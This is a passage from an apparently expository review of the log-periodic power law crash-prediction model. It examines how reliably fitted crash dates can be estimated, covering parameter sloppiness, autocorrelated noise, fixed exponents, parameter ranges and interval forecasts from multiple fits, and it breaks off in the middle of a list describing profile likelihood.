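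Sornette and colleagues replied that such a scan holds the other parameters fixed, and that a local minimum found this way might disappear once the others can vary. The Hessian for log-prices supports their reply. The curvature along ω is about 1.1 with every other parameter fixed, but about 0.0017, or some 650 times smaller, when the others can readjust. Most of this drop comes from letting the phase φ readjust. If ω rises by 0.154 and φ falls by 0.967, the oscillation is unchanged at 530 days before tc and shifts only slightly on either side of that point. Filimonov and Sornette removed this same trade-off from the search by letting regression find the phase.

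The curvature in tc is about as small with the other parameters fixed as with them free, so fixing them does not help with tc. In Liberatore's fits to four historical bubbles, ω had correlations above 0.9 in absolute value with both tc and φ near the best fit. An analyst who sets ω slightly wrong can therefore still get a good fit, because tc and φ shift to compensate, but the predicted date will be wrong.

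Sornette and colleagues accept that "sloppiness is real, but is not an issue with an appropriate methodology", by which they mean a broad search before the local one. The criticism that a fit lacked a broad search hardly applies to one that started from 20,000 points. A better search also cannot make the valley steeper, and neither could the 2011 scheme.

Their stronger objection to the 834-day window is that, over such long periods, the simple formula gradually diverges from real prices, as it did when they fitted the S&P 500 from 1980. This is a reason to distrust the Hessian tables as a description of the 1987 bubble. However, they also report good results from the same formula with windows of up to 1,500 days, when an analyst combines fits over several window lengths.

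### From curvature to an error in days

Curvature alone does not say how wrong a date is likely to be, because that also depends on the noise. For small errors that are independent from day to day, least-squares theory gives

variance of the fitted tc = 2σ² / (N − 7) × [H⁻¹]

where σ is the typical error, N is the number of days, and [H⁻¹] is the entry for tc in the inverse of the Hessian. For the raw-price fit of 1987, N is 834, σ is about 70 index points, and the seven curvatures and their directions give an entry of 0.095. The standard error of the date is then about one day. By this calculation a sloppy model could still give an excellent date.

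The calculation fails because the errors are not independent. An index that is above the fitted curve today will probably be above it tomorrow. Brée and colleagues reproduced the errors of the 1987 fit with an autoregressive process, in which each day's error is 94% of the previous day's plus a new random shock of about 25 points. In this process, an error takes about 11 days to fade by half. For estimating a slow trend, 834 such prices contain about as much information as 26 independent ones, which makes the standard error nearly six times as large.

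Prices can stay above or below the fitted curve for weeks, which explains much of why the date can move so far. A few independent errors near the end of the window would largely cancel, but a run of several weeks above the curve looks like faster growth, and the fit responds by changing the fitted date, tc. Brée and colleagues note that adding or deleting a single price sometimes even changes whether the fit indicates a bubble.

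The one-day figure also uses all prices up to the crash, when a forecast is no longer useful. A forecaster has to fit prices that end earlier, and the formula above holds only for small errors. To estimate the likely error in the date at that stage, researchers have to generate series with a known tc and fit them.

### Tests on series with a known date

Brée and colleagues made 1,000 series by adding the autoregressive noise to the log-periodic curve from the 1987 Hang Seng fit. They fitted each series repeatedly as it grew towards tc. From about 60 trading days before the end, the average of the fitted dates was right. They call this remarkable and suggest that a stable average could serve as a crash warning.

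A forecaster, however, has only one series and cannot take that average. In single series, the standard deviation of the fitted date was about half the time remaining, or about 30 days with 60 days to go.

How wide an interval follows from this depends on the version of the paper. In the 2010 preprint, Brée and colleagues give an 80% interval that extends a third of the remaining time on either side of tc. A normal distribution with their standard deviation would put the date inside that interval only about half the time. The published version widens it to half the remaining time on either side, which is one standard deviation, and calls it the "20–80%" window. One standard deviation on either side covers 68% of cases, and the range between the 20th and 80th percentiles covers 60%. A true 80% interval extends 0.64 of the remaining time each way:

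| Interval, with 60 days left | Earliest | Latest | Coverage if errors are normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 preprint, labelled 80% | day 40 | day 80 | 50% |
| Published version, labelled 20–80% | day 30 | day 90 | 68% |
| Recalculated 80% interval | day 22 | day 98 | 80% |

Both versions give a 95% interval that runs from today to twice the remaining time. In the words of the published paper, the crash "can occur any day at 95% confidence". Even the recalculated figures assume that the fitted dates follow a normal distribution. The paper justifies this on the grounds that the residuals do, but normal residuals do not make the fitted tc normal, because tc enters the formula non-linearly and cannot fall before the last price.

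In other respects, the test conditions favor the model. The series are log-periodic, whereas a market may not be. Brée and colleagues also chose the 1987 crash because the formula fits it better than other crashes, and they report worse results with the parameters from those crashes. The 834-day objection does not apply either, because the artificial curve follows the formula over the whole window.

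In their own test, Sornette and colleagues generated a log-periodic curve with tc at day 300, m = 0.7 and ω = 10, kept the first 240 days, and added random noise. They made 200 series with normally distributed noise and 200 with heavier-tailed noise that resembles market returns, and kept the ten best fits for each series. The fitted date averaged day 296 with normal noise and day 295 with heavy-tailed noise, with standard deviations of 20 and 21 days. Because the last price was 60 days before the true tc, they concluded that the method has "significant skills" in forecasting it.

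Their artificial bubble is extreme. With their parameters (B = −0.1, C = 0.02), the power-law trend alone multiplies the price by 39 in 240 days. But the oscillation is high at the start and low at the end, so the price rises about 12-fold over the period. The steepest of the 11 Hang Seng bubbles that Brée and Joseph studied rose 6.4-fold over more than 15 months. In a least-squares fit, the error in tc depends on the noise relative to the size of the bubble, so halving B and C with the same noise would roughly double the error.

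The oscillations are also stronger than the model allows. Because crash risk cannot be negative, |C| can be at most 0.007 for these values of B, m and ω, but the series has 0.02. At this strength, a shift in tc moves the oscillating part of the curve up to three times as much as it moves the trend. Most of the information about tc in these series therefore comes from swings that the model's own theory rules out. On real prices, by contrast, Brée and colleagues found that leaving out the oscillations made the date only slightly less precise.

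The noise in the test by Sornette and colleagues has a standard deviation of 5% of the largest log-price, or about 0.41, so a typical error raises the price by half or cuts it by a third. They rightly present this as a demanding choice. But each day's error is independent of the last, so 240 of them average out well. If the errors persisted from day to day as in the test by Brée and colleagues, 240 prices would give about as much information about a slow trend as seven prices with independent errors, and the formula has seven parameters. Sornette and colleagues later accept that an autoregressive process describes the residuals of real bubbles reasonably well, but their test does not use one.

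Despite these differences, the results are fairly close. With 60 days left, one group found a standard deviation of 20 days and the other 30. The groups disagree mainly about how useful such an estimate is. A standard deviation of 20 or 30 days would be very useful to a fund manager who wants to know whether a bubble will last another month or another year, but close to useless to a trader who wants to sell in the right week. Both judgments assume that the standard deviation is no larger for real prices than for the artificial ones.

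### Dates that come out late

Liberatore's test uses a harder kind of noise, a random walk, in which each day's shock stays in the price permanently, as most shocks do in an efficient market. Autoregressive noise may describe the residuals of real fits well because the fitted curve follows some of the price's slow wandering and leaves only the faster part in the residuals. The fact that residuals fade within weeks is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the shocks themselves fade.

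Liberatore generated 1,000-day price series with the true tc 100 days after the last price. One set had daily shocks of 0.5% and oscillations weak enough to satisfy the condition on crash risk. The other had daily shocks of 2% and oscillations four times as strong, which violate the condition. For comparison, the daily changes of the Hang Seng between 1970 and 2008 had a standard deviation of about 1.9%.

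| Test | Series | Noise | Days left to true tc | Average error in tc | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brée and colleagues | 1,000 | fades by half in 11 days | 60 | about 0 | standard deviation 30 days |
| Sornette and colleagues | 200 per noise type | independent each day | 60 | 4 to 5 days early | standard deviation 20 to 21 days |
| Liberatore, weak oscillations | 5 | random walk, 0.5% a day | 100 | 63 days late | from 5 days early to 166 days late |
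| Liberatore, strong oscillations | 5 | random walk, 2% a day | 100 | 19 days early | range of about 110 days |

When oscillations were weak, the fitted date was almost always late, by 63 trading days on average, although the noise was only about a quarter of the Hang Seng's. Liberatore conjectures that the fit puts the date too late when oscillations are weak and too early when they are strong. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the oscillations from that of the noise, because both were four times as large in the second set. The averages are also rough, since each set had only five series. In the paper's closing discussion, Liberatore contradicts the finding by writing that weak oscillations make the date too early.

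A bias toward late dates is still plausible. Since tc must come after the last price, a fit made 100 days before the true date can be at most 100 days early, but it can be late by any amount. When the data constrain the date only weakly, the late errors are larger and pull the average up.

The fits to historical bubbles, where Liberatore ended the data a few weeks or months before the peak, show the same tendency:

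| Bubble | Trading days from last price to actual end | Trading days from last price to fitted tc |
|---|---|---|
| Dow Jones, 1929 | 27 | 344 |
| S&P 500, 1987 | 46 | 131 |
| S&P 500, 2007 | 71 | 105 |
| Gold fund, 2009 | 24 | 40 |

All four dates are late, the one for 1929 by more than a year. Giving more weight to recent prices did not remove the problem. The model allows for crashes before tc, which could explain some of the delay. But the artificial series with weak oscillations had the same error, even though the true tc was known and no crash came before it. So at least part of the delay probably comes from the fitting. Liberatore concluded that the best fit was not a workable indicator for traders.

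Some of the model's proponents have since replaced the single fitted date with an interval. In *Modified Profile Likelihood Inference and Interval Forecast*, Filimonov, Demos and Sornette (2016) write that earlier work had shown estimates of tc to be "in general quite unstable". Their interval allows for uncertainty in the other parameters, including the exponent m, whose changes can offset changes in tc when the model is fitted.

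## Does fixing the exponent make the date more reliable?

If a change in m can offset a change in tc, one remedy is to stop m from changing. An analyst who decides in advance that m is 0.33 has one number fewer to estimate, and the fitted date moves less when the data change. A steady date can still be wrong, though, and how wrong depends on what the analyst has fixed. There are four common restrictions:

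- setting m to a constant;
- setting ω, or equivalently λ, to a constant;
- letting m and ω vary, but only within a range;
- removing the oscillations by setting C to 0.

Finding A, B and C by regression does not reduce the number of free parameters. In *Modeling the Stock Market prior to large crashes*, Johansen and Sornette argue that theirs is not a seven-parameter nonlinear fit, because only four of the parameters need a search. This does reduce the computation, but all seven parameters still adjust to the prices. Their point therefore does not answer the concern Laloux, Potters and colleagues raise in *Are Financial Crashes Predictable?* about fitting that many parameters to noisy data.

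### How the exponent trades against the date

Leave out the oscillations for now and write y for the log-price, so that y = A + B(tc − t)^m. The slope y′ is the daily gain, and the curvature y″ is the amount by which the daily gain grows each day:

y′ = −Bm(tc − t)^(m−1)

y″ = −Bm(1 − m)(tc − t)^(m−2)

Dividing the curvature by the slope removes B:

y″/y′ = (1 − m)/(tc − t)

If this ratio is 0.01 per day, each day's gain is 1% larger than the previous day's. An analyst who measures the ratio on a chart learns the value of (1 − m)/(tc − t), but neither m nor tc on its own. The time left therefore depends on the m that the analyst assumes:

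| Assumed m | Time left if the daily gain grows by 1% a day |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 days |
| 0.33 | 67 days |
| 0.5 | 50 days |
| 0.7 | 30 days |

To tell these cases apart, the analyst needs to measure how fast the ratio is changing, which takes the third derivative. Dividing y‴/y″ by y″/y′ gives (2 − m)/(1 − m). This is 2.5 for m = 0.33 and 4.3 for m = 0.7, so m would be easy to find in a perfectly smooth series.

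Noise in real prices hides the difference between curves with different exponents and end dates. Suppose two curves are at the same level today, both rising by 0.3% a day, with the daily gain itself growing by 1% a day. If one has m = 0.33 and the other has m = 0.7, the first ends in 67 days and the second in 30. Yet the curves were only 0.4% apart 50 days ago and 1.6% apart 100 days ago. The Hang Seng's daily changes had a standard deviation of 1.9%, which is larger than either gap. The gap 200 days ago was about 5%, so longer windows help, but only if real prices follow the formula for that long.

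Fixing the exponent will make the dates from different windows agree better, because the exponent can no longer vary between them. But any error in the fixed value shifts the date in the same direction in every window, so it can't be detected from the spread of the dates. If the analyst sets the exponent to m0 when its true value is m, the estimated time left is (1 − m0)/(1 − m) times the true time left.

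The error could be large, because fitted exponents differ from crash to crash. Johansen and Sornette report 0.45 for 1929, 0.33 for 1987, 0.34 for Hong Kong in 1997 and 0.60 for Wall Street in 1998. If the daily gain is growing by 1% a day, an exponent of 0.33 implies 67 days left and an exponent of 0.60 implies 40. Johansen and Sornette argue that we should expect such differences because noise changes the exponent from one bubble to the next.

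The exponent also depends on the currency. In *Self-Similar Log-Periodic Structures in Western Stock Markets from 2000*, researchers converted the German DAX index from euros to dollars and three US indices from dollars to euros. The oscillations stayed the same, but the trends changed so much that they ruled out a universal exponent. An exponent fixed at 0.33 therefore cannot be right for both the dollar and euro prices of the same index.

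### An exponent of zero

Vandewalle, Ausloos, Boveroux and Minguet, a group at the University of Liège in Belgium that became known for a forecast of the October 1997 fall, replaced the power law with a logarithm:

y = A + B ln x · [1 + C cos(ω ln x + φ)], where x = (tc − t)/tc

As m approaches 0, the power law in the log-periodic formula becomes a logarithm, because (x^m − 1)/m approaches ln x. Using the logarithm removes one parameter. In *Crashes*, Ausloos, Ivanova and Vandewalle explain that nonlinear fits with seven parameters do not easily give values that stay stable when the data change slightly, and that published values of m varied widely. They would have liked m to be the same for all crashes, as exponents are for whole classes of phase transitions in physics, but thought this "an unrealistic dream". *Econophysics* (2013), a later account of the work, gives physical precedents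 for the logarithm, such as the electrical resistance of magnetic materials near the temperature at which they lose their magnetism.

Johansen and Sornette object that a logarithm makes the price infinite at tc, which would require traders with infinite wealth. In the economic derivation, m = 0 also makes a crash certain before tc, so rational traders would not hold the asset. The Liège group treats its date as the latest possible one, since the index must fall before it reaches infinity. On this reading, the logarithm is a curve that fits well for a while, without the economic derivation behind it.

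The trade-off formula predicts that the logarithm will give late dates, because the time left is longer for m = 0 than for any m between 0 and 1. This matches Johansen and Sornette's fits to almost eight years of prices up to the last peak before each of the 1929 and 1987 crashes. The logarithm put the end of the bubble seven weeks after the crash in 1929 and three months after it in 1987. An extended log-periodic formula with m free came within two weeks both times. Johansen and Sornette also found that the logarithm's errors began to grow about nine months before the crash.

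This comparison does not isolate the effect of fixing m. The extended formula has nine parameters and the logarithmic formula has six, and Johansen and Sornette fitted the extended formula to the log-price but the logarithmic formula to the index itself. Both fits also rely on hindsight, because the data end at the peak.

The Liège group's own figures show the effect of the exponent more cleanly. Ausloos and colleagues fitted the trend alone to three share indices, using the same data each time and changing only the fixed exponent. They write the exponent with the opposite sign, so their values of 0, 1/3 and 1/2 correspond to m = 0, −1/3 and −1/2 in the log-periodic formula. All three lie outside the range between 0 and 1 that the theory allows, and each makes the price infinite at tc. R is their measure of how well the curve fits, with 1 as a perfect fit:

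| Index and period | Date if m = 0 | Date if m = −1/3 | Date if m = −1/2 | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dow Jones, 1980–87 | Nov 1987 | Mar 1988 | Jun 1988 | 0.951–0.956 |
| S&P 500, 1980–87 | Nov 1987 | Jun 1988 | Oct 1988 | 0.947–0.949 |
| FTSE, 1980–87 | Nov 1987 | Mar 1988 | May 1988 | 0.956–0.960 |
| Dow Jones, 1990–97 | Dec 1997 | May 1998 | Sep 1998 | 0.978–0.982 |
| S&P 500, 1990–97 | Nov 1997 | May 1998 | Sep 1998 | 0.974–0.976 |
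| FTSE, 1990–97 | Jun 1998 | Jul 1999 | Feb 2000 | 0.948–0.951 |

Changing the exponent moves the date by 7 to 20 months, while R changes by at most 0.005. Ausloos and colleagues give standard errors of only one to five weeks for the dates. For the S&P 500 before 1987, the fit with m = 0 gives a date in November 1987 with a standard error of 11 days, but changing m to −1/3 shifts the date by about 200 days. The standard errors are small because they leave out uncertainty about the exponent.

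These figures also allow a check on the trade-off formula. If all three curves match the same slope and curvature at some point in the data, the formula implies that the date should move 1.5 times as far when m goes from 0 to −1/2 as when it goes from 0 to −1/3. In the six series, it moves 1.55 to 1.65 times as far.

The quality of the fit is of little help in choosing an exponent. In four of the six series, R is slightly higher for the negative exponents, although m = 0 gives dates much closer to the falls of October 1987 and October 1997. Choosing the exponent with the best fit would have given the worse date in those four series.

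Volcanologists face the same choice in the failure forecast method, which predicts an eruption, or the breaking of a material, from a signal that speeds up, such as the rate of small earthquakes. The method assumes that the rate X grows as dX/dt = kX^α, so it becomes infinite at a finite time if α is above 1. According to *Probabilistic enhancement of the Failure Forecast Method using a stochastic differential equation* (2018), most observations in volcanology give α between 1.7 and 2.3. With α = 2, the inverse rate, 1/X, falls along a straight line, and the forecast is the time when the line reaches zero. This is the same assumption as the Liège logarithm, since the slope of a price curve with exponent m corresponds to a rate with α = 1 + 1/(1 − m). Extending the current slope of 1/X to zero gives a time left that is α − 1 times the true one. The forecast time left is therefore 30% too long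 if α is really 2.3 and 30% too short if it is 1.7. An exponent of m = 0.33 corresponds to α of about 2.5, which would make it 49% too long. *Point process models for quasi-periodic volcanic earthquakes* (2018) notes that most applications of the method look back at past eruptions, so they provide little evidence of how well a fixed α works in advance.

### A fixed pace for the oscillations

The oscillations offer a second way to find the date, and they involve a similar trade-off. As in Liberatore's shortcut, λ and the gap between two troughs together determine how far the second trough is from tc:

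days from second trough to tc = gap/(λ − 1)

If two troughs are 100 days apart, tc is 100 days after the second trough for λ = 2 and 50 days after it for λ = 3. Two troughs are enough to calculate tc if λ is fixed, and a third would let the analyst measure λ.

Stanisław Drożdż and several co-workers argue that λ is close to 2 in all markets and on all time scales. *Imprints of log-periodic self-similarity in the stock market* bases this partly on similar values in other complex systems. In *Log-periodic self-similarity*, Drożdż, Grümmer and colleagues use λ = 2 for markets ranging from gold around 1980 to US shares since 1800, and expect a single value to make forecasts much more powerful. Later papers kept this value, including *World Financial 2014-2016 Market Bubbles* (2016) for oil and the dollar, and *Bitcoin market route to maturity?* (2018), which assumes it for the Bitcoin bubble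 that ended in December 2017.

Other researchers also find a nearly universal λ, but a different one. The average ω of 6.36 from the studies by Johansen and Sornette means a λ of about 2.7. Johansen, in *Characterization of large price variations in financial markets*, remarks that this is very close to e, the base of natural logarithms, and that a model of the market ought to explain why. *On the nature of the stock market*, a thesis, puts the universal value between 2.5 and 3.0 and calls it an open problem. The difference matters for the date:

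| λ | ω | Days from second trough to tc, for a gap of 100 days | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.62 | 13 | 161 | upper limit on ω in Filimonov and Sornette |
| 2 | 9.06 | 100 | Drożdż and colleagues |
| 2.21 | 7.92 | 83 | upper end of the range 6.36 ± 1.56 |
| 2.69 | 6.36 | 59 | average of earlier fits |
| 3.70 | 4.80 | 37 | lower end of the range 6.36 ± 1.56 |

Drożdż and co-workers regard as universal a value outside the range that Johansen and Sornette drew from over thirty crashes. From the same two troughs, the two groups would get dates about 40 days apart.

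Real troughs do not settle the value of λ. Laloux and colleagues picked out the main minima of the S&P 500 from 1994 to August 1997, which were 403, 182 and 97 days apart. The first two gaps give λ = 2.21, and the last two give 1.88. The troughs converge 80 days after the August minimum if λ is 2.21, 97 days after it if λ is 2, and 111 days after it if λ is 1.88. The Hong Kong index had minima on the same dates, but it also had at least two other obvious minima between the first and the second, and including them would rule out a constant ratio.

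Even with λ fixed, the analyst still has to decide which troughs count. In *Prediction oriented variant of financial log-periodicity and speculating about the stock market*, Drożdż, Grümmer and colleagues describe an oil forecast drawn in September 2004 while "insisting on using λ = 2", although one of the troughs did not look convincing. When a sharp rise and fall does not fit the sequence, the group can class it as a "super-bubble", a short bubble with its own oscillations on top of a long one. In *Log-periodic self-similarity* they warn that an analyst who overlooks super-bubbles may find many different values for λ. They may be right, but the assumption that λ = 2 then partly determines how they read the chart, so a chart read this way is weak evidence that λ is 2.

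A forecast for the S&P 500 shows how a fixed λ can keep a date steady. In *Current log-periodic view on future world market development*, Drożdż, Kwapień and colleagues (2008) fitted data up to February 2007 with λ = 2 and got an end date of 1 November 2009. They left out a dip in mid-2004, which they considered a remnant of the previous decline, although it was about as deep as the one they counted in 2006. A year later they added twelve months of prices and adjusted the overall trend, but left the log-periodic part and therefore the date unchanged. The index had peaked in October 2007, two years before the forecast end. The same paper used λ = 2 for oil and gave 11 July 2008 as the latest date for the end of its super-bubble, which was very close to the actual peak. These two mixed results are not enough to show whether λ = 2 is right.

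### Ranges for m and ω

Most current work limits the parameters to ranges, which is a milder restriction than fixing them at constants. Johansen derived the two best-known ranges, 0.33 ± 0.18 for m and 6.36 ± 1.56 for ω, by fitting normal distributions to histograms of the values from earlier fits to more than 30 bubbles. Each range is the mean plus or minus one standard deviation. For a few bubbles, the histograms include the two best fits instead of only the best one, which produces a second cluster of ω around 11.5, nearly twice the main value.

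The ± therefore marks one standard deviation, and about a third of a normal distribution lies further than that from its mean. If m and ω vary independently, fewer than half of the bubbles used to derive the ranges would fall inside both. Brée and Joseph's Hong Kong result of 7 out of 11 in *Testing for financial crashes using the Log Periodic Power Law model* is thus no worse than the ranges would lead one to expect, although it sounds like a poor score for a rule about crashes.

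Johansen and Sornette go further in *Endogenous versus Exogenous Crashes in Financial Markets* and define a bubble that grows from within by this pattern. They attribute a crash without the pattern to outside news. Under this definition, crashes with unusual values of m and ω cannot be evidence against the ranges.

Filimonov and Sornette set their wider limits on ω, from 6 to 13, because faster oscillations fit random noise and slower ones become part of the trend. Every search returns some fit, so they need limits to discard the meaningless ones.

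Limiting m to a range also limits the date to a range. If the daily gain grows by 1% a day, m between 0.15 and 0.51 puts the end of the bubble 49 to 85 days away. Widening the range to between 0.1 and 0.9 puts it 10 to 90 days away, which hardly restricts the date. When the best fit runs into a limit, as in three of Hosseinzadeh's four fits to the Tehran index, that limit acts as a fixed value that the analyst never meant to choose. Filimonov and Sornette's plots of the best m and ω for each candidate tc show which dates the limits exclude.

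When the best fit lies outside the range, Brée and Joseph propose searching without restrictions and rejecting the model if the best m is 1 or more. They point out that changing the rules could make the model pass in two of the four cases outside the ranges. The 1980 bubble would pass if the lower limit for m were 0.01, and the 1981 bubble would need a ban on exponents above 1. They see no such remedy for 1973 and 2000. They also report that a worse fit lies inside the ranges for all of these bubbles except 1973. However, the closest fit they list for 1981 has m = 0.76, well above the limit of 0.51.

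Sornette and colleagues think prices are too noisy to choose a fit by its error alone. They answer that the limits keep the fit financially sensible, and call this a "smell test", a phrase borrowed from the economist Robert Solow. They deny that this protects the model from refutation, because criteria other than m also decide whether there is a bubble.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. Brée and Joseph's rule is better for testing whether a bubble follows the formula, since a search that accepts only sensible fits will find one in almost any rising market. Sornette and colleagues have the better argument for estimating the crash date of a bubble already known to follow the formula, because knowledge about m from earlier bubbles is useful. The 1980 Hong Kong fits illustrate both points, because the best fit lies outside the range and the fit inside it gives the better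 date. But the data end at the peak, so any rule that favours early dates would have looked good.

Brée and Joseph also suggest that the ranges for m and ω should depend on each other, rather than being set separately, because the fit error barely changes when both parameters change together.

### Leaving out the oscillations

The simplest way to shrink the formula is to set C to 0, which also removes ω and φ and leaves a plain power law. Brée and colleagues report that this lost only a little precision on real prices, but they give no figures. They conclude that the main step taken on faith is fitting a curve that contains a singularity, and that the debate about tc has little to do with the oscillations.

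The limit on crash risk helps to explain this. When tc shifts by a day, the trend changes by |B|m(tc − t)^(m−1), and the oscillating part changes by at most |C|√(m² + ω²) · (tc − t)^(m−1). In a bubble that obeys the theory, |C|√(m² + ω²) is at most |B|m, so a shift in tc changes the oscillations no more than it can change the trend, and refitting ω and φ can cancel much of the change in the oscillations. Stronger oscillations would pin down the date better, but they would violate the theory that defines what the date means.

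A plain power law with negative B and positive m never falls before the critical time, so Brée and Joseph's objection to fitted curves that sometimes fall does not apply to it. It also matches the simpler version of the derivation, in which traders are arranged on a flat grid.

A curve without oscillations can absorb the swings of real prices around the trend only by bending, which can shift the fitted date. Johansen and Sornette fitted a logarithmic curve without oscillations to the S&P 500 before 1987. Starting the data at a low point in early 1980 put the date in mid-December 1987, while starting at the next high point, about 15 months later, moved it by about five weeks. They warn that the effect would be much larger in a shorter series. The trade-off between the exponent m and the date tc also applies in full without the oscillations, so setting C to 0 gives an analyst more reason to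 worry about the exponent.

### What fixing the exponent could gain

None of these researchers compared fixed and free exponents on prices that came after the fitting window. The Liège fits and those of Johansen and Sornette are in-sample, and the fits to artificial series by Brée and colleagues and by Sornette and colleagues all leave the exponent m free. It is still unknown whether fixing m improves forecasts, but some of the published numbers allow a rough estimate.

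How much fixing the exponent m helps depends on how much its true value varies between bubbles. Suppose 60 days remain, the analyst sets m to 0.33, and the true values scatter around 0.33 with a standard deviation of 0.18. If the fit matches the slope and curvature at the last price, the typical error from this scatter is 60 × 0.18/0.67, or 16 days, which is less than the 30-day spread that Brée and colleagues found with m free. But a fit uses the whole window, so the match is more likely to lie well before the last price. If it lies 100 days earlier, the typical error is 160 × 0.18/0.67, or 43 days, and fixing m makes the date worse. Both estimates leave out the noise that remains when m is fixed.

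The scatter of 0.18 in the fitted values of m across more than 30 real bubbles may be mostly estimation error. Sornette and colleagues generated all their artificial series with m = 0.7 and ω = 10, but the fitted values of m still had a standard deviation of 0.15 with normal noise and 0.18 with heavy-tailed noise. For ω, the standard deviations were 1.43 and 1.47, compared with 1.56 across the real bubbles. Fits to bubbles that all shared one exponent and one log-frequency could therefore scatter about as much as the real fits do. If real bubbles do share one exponent, fixing m close to its true value would remove a large part of the error.

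This is the best argument for fixing m, but it has weaknesses. The noise in those series is stronger than in most markets and unrelated from day to day, and the searches behind the real fits allowed only values of m between 0 and 1, which limits how far the fitted values can scatter. The currency result is also evidence against a single true exponent. Fixing m at the wrong value also causes a large error in the date. By the trade-off formula, setting m to 0.33 in the artificial series with m = 0.7 would give 134 days left instead of 60, an error more than three times the 20-day spread with m free.

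An analyst who has no good value for m can instead leave it free and use profile likelihood, which gives a wider interval around tc.

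## Can many unstable fits be combined into a trustworthy interval?

Adding or dropping a few days of prices can move the fitted date by weeks, so most groups that publish forecasts no longer rely on one fit. They fit the formula to many windows and report a range of dates, usually with a percentage such as 80%. That percentage is the share of fitted dates that fall in the range. Anyone who wants to act on the range needs to know its coverage, which is how often such ranges contain the true date and can be very different from the reported percentage.

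### From many windows to one range

Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2009), in *Bubble Diagnosis and Prediction of the 2005-2007 and 2008-2009 Chinese stock market*, set out the usual procedure:

1. Fix the last day of the data and move the first day forward in steps of five days, which gives shorter and shorter windows. The analyst can also fix the first day and move the last.
2. Fit the formula to every window.
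3. Discard the fits that do not describe a bubble. Jiang and colleagues kept a fit only if B was negative, m was between 0 and 1, and tc came after the last price.
4. Sort the remaining dates and cut the same share off each end. Cutting 20% off each end leaves the central 60%, and cutting 10% leaves the central 80%.

For the Shanghai bubble that peaked on 16 October 2007, the data ended on 10 October, and the 124 fitted windows had start dates from October 2005 to May 2007. The peak fell within the range of the fitted dates. But the data stopped only six days before the peak, and step 3 removed every date earlier than the last price, so no date in the range could be more than a few days early. Step 3 also discarded 52 of the 124 fits (42%), so the percentages and the range reflect only the fits that found a bubble with an end still to come.

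The number of fits can also be small. For a forecast dated 10 July 2009, the group moved the start date of the fitting window in steps of 15 days and obtained ten fits. The fitted dates ran from 10 July to 10 August, and the group gave this full range as the 80% interval. The fits were not independent, because all ten windows ended on the same day and shared at least the last two months of prices. If they had been independent draws from one distribution, their range would have had an 82% chance (9/11) of containing the date from an eleventh fit, which is close to the stated 80%. That is still not the probability that the range contains the true end of the bubble.

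### Why agreement between windows proves little

Two windows that end on the same day, one of 500 days and one of 490, share 98% of their data. If both fits give a date in early March, the second therefore adds little evidence for that date. With errors as persistent as those Brée and colleagues found for the 1987 Hang Seng bubble, 500 prices carry about as much information on a slow trend as 15 independent ones, and the ten extra days add about as much as a third of an independent price.

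A rough calculation gives the size of the effect. Suppose that the error in the date shrinks with the square root of the number of prices, as the error of an average does, and that the date from the long window is typically wrong by 30 days. The two dates will then typically differ by

30 × √(500/490 − 1) ≈ 4 days

The likely error is seven times the four-day difference between the dates, so a forecaster who sees only that difference may wrongly believe that the end of the bubble is known to within a week. If the shorter window has 250 days instead of 490, the same formula gives a typical difference of 30 days. The spread of the dates therefore depends on how far apart the analyst sets the start dates, although the uncertainty about the end of the bubble is the same in both cases. Fitting more windows in between makes the histogram of dates smoother but adds no price data.

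Brée and colleagues object more generally that the dates spread because the model is sloppy and tc is one of its least determined parameters. Small changes to the window would scatter the dates whatever the real uncertainty was, so they see no guarantee that the resulting distribution "corresponds to anything meaningful". They add that published ranges are usually narrower than their own artificial test supports, even though that test was a favourable case, and conclude that the ranges are probably too optimistic.

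The July 2009 forecast supports the first point better than the second. If the standard deviation is half the time remaining, as in the artificial test, a forecast centred 16 days ahead should have an 80% interval about 20 days wide. The group's interval was 31 days wide. Its repeat analysis on 14 July gave a 15-day interval, close to the 16 days that the test implies. (The index peaked on 4 August, inside the first interval and one day after the end of the second.) So neither interval was especially narrow. But five more days of data and a new set of fits roughly halved the width, which is hard to explain if the width measures how much information the prices contain about the end.

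Fits to windows with the same end date also share errors. If prices run above the curve in the final weeks, every fitted date moves in the same direction, and the spread of dates doesn't reveal the error. Varying the end date as well helps a little, but it can introduce hindsight. Shu, Song and Zhu (2021), in *The 'COVID' Crash of the 2020 U.S. Stock Market*, pooled 99 fits to the Wilshire 5000, a broad index of US shares, with end dates from 7 February to 4 March 2020. The central 60% of the fitted dates ran from 18 February to 27 March, and the index peaked on 19 February. Some of the windows ended after the peak, and the search allowed no date before a window's last price. Shu and colleagues rightly call this analysis a post-mortem.

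### Reshuffling the residuals

Sornette and colleagues use a different way to get many fits from one bubble, called a block bootstrap:

1. Fit the formula to the real prices and calculate the residuals.
2. Cut the residuals into blocks of 25 days and put the blocks in random order.
3. Add the reordered residuals to the fitted curve, which gives an artificial price series.
4. Fit the formula to the artificial series and record the date.
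5. Repeat this many times and take the central 80% of the dates.

This improves on overlapping windows because every artificial series contains a new arrangement of the noise, so the spread of the fitted dates measures how far noise can move the date. Errors tend to last for weeks, and shuffling blocks preserves most of that tendency, which shuffling single days would destroy. The analyst also doesn't have to assume that the errors follow a normal distribution.

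Sornette and colleagues say that the artificial residuals have the same dependence as the original ones up to a month. This overstates the match, because each cut between blocks breaks the dependence between the days on either side. With 25-day blocks, two residuals 11 days apart end up in different blocks 44% of the time. If the residuals fade by half in 11 days, as in the 1987 case, these blocks understate the error of a slow trend by about 30%. Longer blocks would preserve more of the dependence, but a 500-day window contains only 20 blocks even at 25 days each.

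The procedure also assumes that the first fit is correct. If that fit put the end a month too late, every artificial series has the same late end, and the interval forms around that date. The residuals are somewhat too small, because a curve with seven free parameters has already fitted part of the noise.

### Weighing every combination of parameters

Brée and colleagues recommend Bayesian estimation, which other researchers had already applied to sloppy models. The analyst gives each parameter a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each value is before anyone looks at the prices. The computer then weights each combination of the seven parameters by its prior plausibility times the likelihood of the observed prices under that combination. Adding up the weights of all combinations with the same tc gives a probability for that date. Sloppiness widens the distribution of tc, because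 the many combinations that fit almost equally well all count.

Filimonov and colleagues left this question for later work. They considered a Bayesian approach but decided against it because the choice of prior adds its own uncertainty. This is a serious concern for the exponent m, because prices constrain it only weakly and the prior therefore largely determines it. Changes in m can also be offset by changes in the fitted date tc, so the prior largely determines the date as well.

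### Trying every date in turn

Filimonov and colleagues instead use a modified profile likelihood, which needs no prior:

1. Choose a candidate date tc.
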